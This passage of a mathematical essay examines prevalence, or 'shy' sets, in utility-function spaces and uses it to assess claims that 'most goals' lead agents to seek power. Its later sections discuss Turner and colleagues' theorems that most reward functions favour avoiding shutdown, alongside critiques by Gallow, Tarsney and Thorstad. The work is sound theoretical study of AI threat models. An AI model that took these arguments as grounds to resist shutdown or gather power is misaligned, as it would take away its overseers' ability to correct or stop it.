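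For an example of F in ℓ², let C be the part of P with norm at most R, and take F to be the M sequences that equal −r at one of the first M outcomes and 0 elsewhere. If adding v to the ith sequence gives a point in C, then vᵢ is at least r and ‖v‖ is at most R + r. Shifting F by v therefore puts at most (R + r)²/r² of its M points in C, which is a small proportion when M is large.

In spaces that are not reflexive, we have to check each convex set separately. The increasing functions in C[0,1] and the functions for which 1 is a best share are both closed convex sets with no interior, but only the increasing functions form a shy set. Ravasini (2022), in *A topological characterisation of Haar null convex sets*, gives two tests for a closed convex set C in a separable Banach space:

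- C is not shy exactly when, for some r > 0, it contains a translate of every compact subset of the ball of radius r around the origin. So the method that worked for P in c₀ works for every closed convex set that is not shy.
- C is not shy exactly when its weak* closure in the second dual contains a ball. The second dual of c₀ is the space of all bounded sequences. There, the closure of P includes (1, 1, 1, …), as the entry-by-entry limit of (1, 0, 0, …), (1, 1, 0, …) and so on, together with the ball of radius 1 around it. P is not shy in c₀ because it is part of a set that does contain a ball, although the centre of the ball lies outside c₀.

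Ravasini also proves that if a sequence of shy, closed, bounded convex sets converges to a closed, bounded convex set, the limit is shy too. So if a closed, bounded convex set is not shy, a sufficiently small change to its boundary can't make it shy.

Almost every continuous utility function has exactly one best share, but almost every square-integrable one has none. For any number N and interval I, the functions in L²[0,1] that are at most N almost everywhere on I form a closed convex set. This set has no interior, because adding a tall spike on a narrow enough part of I changes a function by as little as we like in the L² norm. By Matoušková's theorem the set is therefore shy, and so is the union of these sets over all whole numbers N and all intervals with rational endpoints. A function outside this union has no upper bound on any interval, and so has no best share.

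Decision theory gives a reason to prefer C[0,1] to L²[0,1]. If two continuous utility functions are within r of each other in the sup norm, the expected utilities they give any lottery also differ by at most r. Two functions can be close in L²[0,1] but differ enormously over a narrow range of shares, so they may lead to very different choices among lotteries concentrated on that range. This argument does not settle whether to use C[0,1] or C¹[0,1], though.

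### Relabelling utilities

Suppose an agent only ranks outcomes and has no preferences about risk. Economists call a utility function ordinal when only the ranking it gives matters. If φ is any strictly increasing function, then φ(u(x)) ranks the outcomes exactly as u(x) does, so both describe the agent equally well.

With n outcomes, smooth relabelling of utilities keeps sets of volume zero at volume zero. If φ has a continuous derivative, then on any bounded region it stretches distances between utilities by at most some factor L, so applying φ to every utility multiplies the volume of a small cube by at most Lⁿ.

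Without smoothness this can fail even for a single outcome. Let X be a random number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are independent and equal 1 with probability 2/3, and let φ(t) be the probability that X is at most t. This φ is continuous and strictly increasing, but singular (its derivative is zero almost everywhere). Let S be the set of numbers for which the proportion of 1s among the binary digits tends to 2/3. For a uniformly distributed number the proportion tends to 1/2 with probability one, so S has length zero. But X belongs to S with probability one, and φ(X) is uniformly distributed on [0,1], so relabelling utilities by φ maps S to a set of length one.

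In infinite dimensions, nonlinear maps can cause trouble without being so irregular. A bi-Lipschitz map changes distances by at most a constant factor in either direction, and on Rⁿ such maps preserve null sets. Matoušková (2000), in *Lipschitz images of Haar null sets*, proved that every separable infinite-dimensional Banach space has a closed set A and a bi-Lipschitz map f of the space onto itself with these properties:

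- A contains a translate of every compact set in the unit ball, so A is not shy.
- Every line meets f(A) in a set of length zero, so f(A) is shy, and a line in any direction is a probe.

The inverse of f therefore turns a shy set into one that is not shy. The title of a 2000 paper by Lindenstrauss, Matoušková and Preiss states a stronger conclusion, *Lipschitz image of a measure-null set can have a null complement*. Banach spaces have several notions of a null set, and a result for one need not hold for another.

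For instance, *Not too well differentiable Lipschitz isomorphisms* (Ives and Preiss, 2000) constructs a Lipschitz isomorphism of ℓ² that maps a cube into a hyperplane. The cube is a product of intervals that fits inside ℓ², so it is compact, and both it and its image are shy. Under Phelps's stricter notion, based on normal distributions, the image is null because it lies in a hyperplane. The cube itself is not null if its sides all have positive length, because a normal distribution centred in it with small enough variances gives it positive probability.

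These theorems are about maps of the space in general, so they don't show that applying one increasing function φ to every utility can make a shy set non-shy. Joly writes in *Adaptation of the generic PDE's results to the notion of prevalence* that every homeomorphism preserves topological genericity, but that it is unclear whether prevalence is stable "even by diffeomorphism".

The choice of utility scale doesn't matter for claims that depend only on the ranking. Let φ be a continuous, strictly increasing function from the real line onto itself, and let E be the set of continuous utility functions with two or more best shares. A function u belongs to E exactly when φ(u) does, so relabelling by φ maps E onto itself. We can therefore call a set of rankings negligible when the continuous utility functions that represent them form a shy set, and relabelling cannot affect the answer. The absence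 of ties between rational shares and the absence of intervals on which u is monotone also depend only on the ranking. Concavity and differentiability depend on the scale too, since an increasing relabelling can create or destroy them.

This defence still assumes that adding functions is the right way to vary them. If errors in utility are proportional, such as a stated value that is 5% too high, multiplication may be more natural. Shi compares the two operations for the set of continuous functions on [0,1] that are zero somewhere, which is shy under multiplication but not under addition. It is not shy under addition because it contains the ball of radius 1/4 around x − 1/2. It is shy under multiplication because the product of a function with a zero and any other function also has a zero, so a measure concentrated on functions without zeros gives probability zero to every multiple of the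 set.

### Expected utility

Economists who study choice under risk can reply that utility is more than ordinal. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of a utility function u, which is unique up to a positive affine change, from u to au + b with a > 0. The functions x, x³ and √x all rank larger shares of the cake above smaller ones. But an agent with utility x is indifferent between half the cake for certain and a coin flip for the whole cake, while one with utility x³ prefers the coin flip and one with utility √x prefers the certain half.

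Positive affine changes preserve prevalence, as Joly notes. If w is a random function whose distribution is a witness for S, then the distribution of aw is a witness for aS + b. A shy set therefore remains shy when everyone's utility is measured in different units or from a different zero point.

This covers a single change of scale applied to everyone. We might instead rescale each agent's utility separately so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, assuming that the whole cake is better than nothing. The numbers a and b then depend on u, so the rescaling is no longer one affine map. We can often avoid this problem by proving the theorem directly for the rescaled functions, using probes that are zero at both ends. For example, the probes x² − x and x³ − x show that almost every rescaled utility function has a single best share. For almost every rescaled u, x² − x takes the same value at every best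 share, and so does x³ − x. The only two different shares at which both probes agree are 0 and 1, which cannot both be best because their utilities are 0 and 1.

The reply covers only agents with suitable preferences over lotteries, and it fixes the scale but not the space. A suitable continuity axiom makes u continuous, but the axioms of expected utility do not make u differentiable. So even for these agents, whether almost every utility function is monotone on some interval depends on whether the space is C[0,1] or C¹[0,1].

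## Whether "most goals" claims can be stated with prevalence

Many claims about goals are about proportions, such as the claim that most utility functions favour staying alive, or that an agent with an unknown goal will probably try to keep its options open. These claims allow for a substantial minority of exceptions. Prevalence defines only "almost none" and "almost all", so people who agree on a function space and a scale of utility can still disagree about whether prevalence has any bearing on "most".

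### A preference between two outcomes

Let a and b be two different shares of a cake, and let H be the set of continuous utility functions with u(a) > u(b). H is an open half-space, meaning it consists of all the functions strictly on one side of a hyperplane, here the set where u(a) = u(b). H contains the ball of radius 1/2 around any function with u(a) − u(b) = 1, so it is not shy. The opposite half-space also contains a ball, so H is not prevalent either.

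For sets in this middle ground, Hunt and colleagues define a lower and an upper density. Take a probability measure μ with compact support, move the set S around the space, and record the lowest and highest probabilities that μ gives to its translates. The lower density is the best lowest probability that any μ can achieve, and the upper density is the smallest highest probability:

ρ₋(S) = sup over μ of inf over v of μ(S + v)

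ρ₊(S) = inf over μ of sup over v of μ(S + v)

If the two are equal, their common value is the relative prevalence of S. Shy sets have relative prevalence 0 and prevalent sets have relative prevalence 1.

H has no relative prevalence, because its densities are as far apart as possible:

1. Let μ be a probability measure with compact support K. Since u(a) − u(b) depends continuously on u, it stays between −M and M on K for some number M.
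2. A function u belongs to H + v exactly when u(a) − u(b) > v(a) − v(b).
3. If v(a) − v(b) = M, no function in K belongs to H + v, so μ(H + v) = 0.
4. If v(a) − v(b) = −M − 1, every function in K belongs to H + v, so μ(H + v) = 1.
5. This works for every μ, so the lower density is 0 and the upper density is 1.

The argument does not depend on infinite dimension. A preference for tea over coffee has the same two densities in R³.

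Most other claims about preferences have the same problem. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves preferences over lotteries unchanged, so a set S defined by such preferences contains every positive multiple of its members. If S contains a ball of radius r around g, it also contains the ball of radius nr around ng for every n. For large enough n, this ball contains a translate of any given compact set, so S has upper density 1. By the same reasoning, S has lower density 0 if its complement contains a ball. The lower density is therefore 0 and the upper density 1 for "the best share is above 1/2", and for any other property of preferences that holds throughout one ball and fails throughout another.

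Relative prevalence can take values between 0 and 1, but for sets that have little to do with preferences. Let S be the set of utility functions u for which u(a) − u(b), rounded down to a whole number, is even. Choose a function w with w(a) − w(b) = 1, and let μ be the distribution of tw, with t uniform between 0 and 2. Every translate of S has probability 1/2 under μ, so S has relative prevalence 1/2. But if u(a) − u(b) = 0.6, then u belongs to S and 2u does not, even though both represent the same preferences.

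Hunt and colleagues also note that every bounded set has relative prevalence zero. Any translate of a set of diameter D covers at most a length D of any segment. The uniform distribution on a segment of length L gives each translate a probability of at most D/L, and we can make L as large as we like. So the continuous utility functions with values between 0 and 1, the range many authors use, have relative prevalence zero, although they do not form a shy set.

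Hunt and colleagues call a set observable if some finite measure gives every translate of it a positive value. The half-space H is observable because, under a suitable normal distribution, u(a) − u(b) exceeds any given number with positive probability. But the opposite half-space is observable too, so observability doesn't determine which preference is more common.

### Nine outcomes against one

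Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The left door gives access to nine outcomes and the right door to one, and the agent can pick any outcome behind the door it opens. If the ten utilities are independent standard normal variables, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the agent opens the left door with probability 9/10.

Now suppose the nine outcomes resemble one another, so that an agent who likes one of them probably likes the rest. We can write their utilities as

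uᵢ = √ρ z + √(1 − ρ) eᵢ, for i = 1, …, 9,

where z and the eᵢ are independent standard normal variables. Each utility is still standard normal, but any two of the nine now have correlation ρ. The tenth utility is independent of the others. As ρ approaches 1, the agent is in effect comparing two independent normal variables, and each is the larger with probability 1/2.

| Correlation among the nine outcomes | Probability that the best outcome is one of the nine |
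|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.54 |
| 0.9999 | 0.504 |

Each of these priors has a positive density everywhere on R¹⁰, so its null sets are exactly the sets of Lebesgue measure zero. An "almost every" claim is therefore true under all five priors or under none of them, but how often the agent opens the left door depends on the prior.

Null sets do not determine any proportion strictly between 0 and 1. Let P be any prior and S any set with 0 < P(S) < 1, and let q be any number strictly between 0 and 1. With probability q, draw from P conditional on being in S; otherwise, draw from P conditional on being outside S. The resulting prior has the same null sets as P and gives S probability q.

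The proof works in any dimension, and Brownian motion gives an example in C[0,1]. If u is a Brownian path, its best share lies in the first nine-tenths of the interval with probability about 0.80, by Lévy's arcsine law. Adding the same linear term cx to every path leaves the null sets unchanged, but the probability falls towards 0 as c becomes large and positive, and rises towards 1 as c becomes large and negative.

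Anyone who wants the answer 9/10 must therefore add an assumption, such as symmetry or independence.

### Counting permutations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that agents with a wide range of final goals would adopt some of the same means, such as staying alive and acquiring resources. Writers on AI call this idea instrumental convergence, and many of their claims about "most goals" are attempts to make it precise.

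In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that moves among finitely many states and receives a reward in each. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all functions we can make by permuting its rewards among the states. One option is optimal for "most" reward functions, compared with another, if in every orbit the functions that make it strictly better than the other are at least as numerous as those that make it strictly worse.

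In their result about shutdown, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose the agent maximises its long-run average reward and could instead remain in some other state. If a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of those two states produces one that makes the other state best. So in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown.

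*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) strengthens the definition to require a ratio of n to one. In its Pac-Man example, the outcomes are death, a cherry and an apple, with utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Of the six orders, four make a fruit the best outcome and two make death the best, a ratio of two to one. For the two doors, the ratio is nine to one. A utility function without ties on ten outcomes has 3,628,800 permutations, of which 3,265,920 put the best outcome behind the left door.

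Turner and Tadepalli also show that the agent need not maximise utility. They consider any decision procedure whose choices we can redirect by permuting its parameters.

The count comes to 9/10 because it weights every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is an assumption, and that in practice people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

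Counting fails when there are infinitely many outcomes. Suppose the outcomes are numbered 1, 2, 3, …, with every tenth one behind the right door and the rest behind the left. The utility functions that give 1 to a single outcome and 0 to all others form one orbit, and infinitely many of them favour each door. The two infinities are equal, so the definition supports a nine-to-one ratio in favour of either door.

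The method still works if we permute only finitely many things. Suppose there are ten identical rooms, nine behind the left door and one behind the right, and the agent can stop anywhere along the length of a room. A utility function is then a continuous function on ten intervals, so the function space is infinite-dimensional. But there are only finitely many ways to permute the rooms, and Turner and Tadepalli's definition allows an infinite set of parameters. Prevalence rules out ties, because almost every continuous utility function on the ten rooms has a single best outcome. The proportion comes from the permutations, since exactly nine-tenths of each such function's orbit puts the best outcome behind the left door.

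Rotations can play the same role for a circle of outcomes, nine-tenths of which lie behind the left door. If we rotate a utility function with a single best outcome through a uniformly random angle, that outcome ends up behind the left door with probability 9/10. A uniform distribution over rotations exists because they form a compact group. The modeller still has to justify the way of measuring distance around the circle, because a different choice would give different rotations and could change the 9/10.

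For the shares of a cake, we might ask for a prior on C[0,1] that stays the same under every continuous, increasing relabelling of the shares. The only such priors describe agents who don't care how much cake they get:

1. Take any two shares x < y strictly between 0 and 1. Some relabelling carries them to any other such pair.
2. The difference |u(x) − u(y)| therefore has the same distribution for every pair.
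3. As y approaches x, the difference tends to 0, because u is continuous. Its distribution does not change, so the difference must be 0 with probability one for every pair.
4. Applying this to all pairs of rational shares shows that u is constant with probability one.

### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow represents an agent's desires by a function from finitely many possible worlds to real numbers. Gallow calls desires "sampled randomly" if their strengths at different worlds are independent and have densities that are symmetric around a common mean. Under these conditions, an agent making a one-off choice between two options with different expected consequences is equally likely to prefer either. The left door has an advantage only because the agent can later pick among its nine outcomes, and if it led to one of them at random, the agent would be no more likely to open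 it than the right door.

When the agent can pick, Gallow's conditions only place the probability that it opens the left door between 1/2 and 511/512, because utilities can vary more at some worlds than at others. Gallow proves that if each of n options leads to different worlds, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best. With ten outcomes, the right-hand outcome therefore has a probability of at least 1/512. Its probability is at most 1/2, since it beats any one of the others only half the time. If its utility varies far less than the others, it is best almost only when all nine others fall below the mean, so its probability is close to 1/512. The probability approaches 1/2 if its utility varies far more. For some results Gallow also assumes that all the utilities are normal with the same variance, which makes the probability of opening the left door 9/10.

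Gallow describes a similar case in which an agent is offered a different prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. Such an agent will probably wait on the first day, because every prize but the first requires waiting. Gallow warns against reading this as a drive for self-preservation. Suppose the agent can choose a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with normally sampled desires may be much more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

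If utility is continuous over a continuum of outcomes, the utilities of different outcomes cannot all be independent random variables. As y approaches x, u(y) tends to u(x). If u(y) were independent of u(x) for every y ≠ x, then u(x) would be independent of itself, which is possible only if it is a fixed number. A model of random continuous utility functions must therefore specify how the utilities of similar outcomes are correlated. In the table above, changing only the correlation moved the answer from 0.90 to almost 1/2.

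### Random agents

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for results that hold for a whole class of priors. There are finitely many outcomes, at least three, and a prior belongs to the class if it satisfies three conditions:

- Permuting the outcomes does not change the prior.
- Every set of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability.
- The constant utility functions have probability zero.

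The correlated priors in the table fail the symmetry condition because they treat the tenth outcome differently. If ties have probability zero, symmetry is enough to give the left door a probability of 9/10.

But symmetry does not settle every choice. Tarsney proves this with an example. In the ten-outcome case, the agent can either eliminate one outcome and receive one of the other nine at random, or raise the probability of one outcome to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12.

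| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating an outcome | Expected utility of boosting an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: utility 0 for one outcome, 1 for the rest | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: utility 1 for one outcome, 0 for the rest | 1/9 | 1/4 |

Of two priors that meet all three conditions, one can put nearly all its probability close to agents who are easy to please, and the other close to agents who are hard to please. The probability that a random agent eliminates an outcome can therefore be near 1 or near 0, depending on the prior. Both priors can have positive densities, in which case they have the same null sets as well as the same symmetry.

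Tarsney also proves an "almost all" result. If every lottery available in one situation lies in the interior of the set of lotteries available in another, then every agent with a non-constant utility function strictly prefers the situation with the larger set.

This result has a counterpart that uses prevalence. Let M be a compact menu of lotteries over shares of the cake, where every lottery gives positive probability to every interval of shares. In the richer situation, the agent picks a lottery from M and also names a share, which replaces the lottery's result with probability 1%. Let u be a continuous utility function that is not constant, and let E be the highest expected utility available from M. Since u is below its maximum on some interval, E is less than max u. The highest expected utility in the richer situation is 0.99E + 0.01 max u, which is greater than E. The constant functions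 form a shy set, so the richer situation is strictly better under almost every continuous utility function.

Tarsney's definition of a random agent is harder to extend. With a continuum of outcomes, the relabelling argument shows that full symmetry conflicts with the requirement that utility is not constant. The volume condition also needs a replacement, since no prior can give positive probability to every Borel set that is not shy. Positive probability for every ball is a possible replacement, but many priors meet that condition, and they assign different probabilities to the same choice.

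### Near-copies of an outcome

One criticism of Turner and colleagues' theorem also depends on how similar outcomes are counted. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

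Thorstad argues that either response to this example is awkward for the theorem's defenders. If they accept the conclusion, they must also accept that designers could make agents safer by adding Dreamland to the agents' environments. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and shutdown being only one state is little evidence that agents will avoid it.

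In the table, the agent chooses one of nine independent outcomes with probability 0.90, but one of nine near-copies with probability only slightly above 1/2. A defender could argue that the ways of staying active differ from one another much more than the Dreamland states do. That is plausible, but it is a claim about correlations between utilities. Counting states cannot establish it, and is impossible when the outcomes form a continuum.

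Thorstad also questions whether permutations describe agents that could easily have existed. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 permutations of these values, 18 make a crime the best outcome. But someone predicting Thorstad's behaviour would be wrong to treat the permutations as equally likely, because Thorstad's values were not drawn at random. The same applies to an agent whose training shapes what it values. Turner and colleagues offer their conclusion for cases without prior information, so the objection limits where the theorem applies but does not refute it.

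### Weighting goals by simplicity

Some writers on AI define a random utility function by drawing a random computer program that assigns a number to each description of an outcome. Each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. This prior can handle infinitely many outcomes without modification.

However, there are only countably many programs, and every countable set of utility functions is shy, as Hunt and colleagues observe. So this prior, like any other, gives probability one to a shy set, and some properties that hold for almost every utility function fail with positive probability under it. For example, almost every continuous utility function has a single best outcome, but a very short program assigns 0 to every outcome, so complete indifference has positive probability.

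The prior also depends on the programming language. Suppose a translator between two languages takes 20 bits in either direction. A utility function's probabilities under the two languages can then differ by a factor of up to about 2²⁰, or roughly a million. The two priors give positive probability to the same utility functions, so they have the same null sets, but the proportion of utility functions with a given property can differ greatly between them.

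None of these approaches to AI goals uses prevalence. For authors who assume finitely many outcomes, it would add nothing to Lebesgue measure.

### Which sample space?

Critics of claims about "most goals" object that the sample space is underspecified, and compare the problem to Bertrand's paradox. In that paradox, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the centre, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint. On this view, "most goals" has no meaning until someone describes the process that produces the goals.

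Defenders reply that some conclusions hold for almost any reasonable sample space. For example, they argue that goals friendly to humans make up a tiny fraction of the possibilities unless we deliberately build specific information into the prior. The critics answer that "almost any sample space" is itself a claim about proportions and has the same problem. They add that natural selection has made legs common among intelligent animals, even though perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs.

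We can measure how much information the defenders' reply requires. Suppose a reference prior gives some set of goals a probability of one in a million. For another prior to give that set a probability of 1/2, it must make some of those goals at least 500,000 times as likely as the reference prior does. That shift takes about 19 bits, as much information as the answers to 19 yes-or-no questions can carry. The defenders are right that specific information is necessary, but selection or training could easily supply that much. Whether it supplies the right information is an empirical question. The calculation also depends on a reference prior, and an infinite-dimensional function space has no standard one.

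One can make such a claim more modestly by naming a class of priors and reporting the range of answers. Gallow's conditions give the left door a probability between 1/2 and 511/512. Tarsney counts a kind of power as instrumentally convergent only if the result holds under every prior in the class. A critic can then object to a particular condition, and a defender can drop that condition and check whether the range still lies above 1/2.
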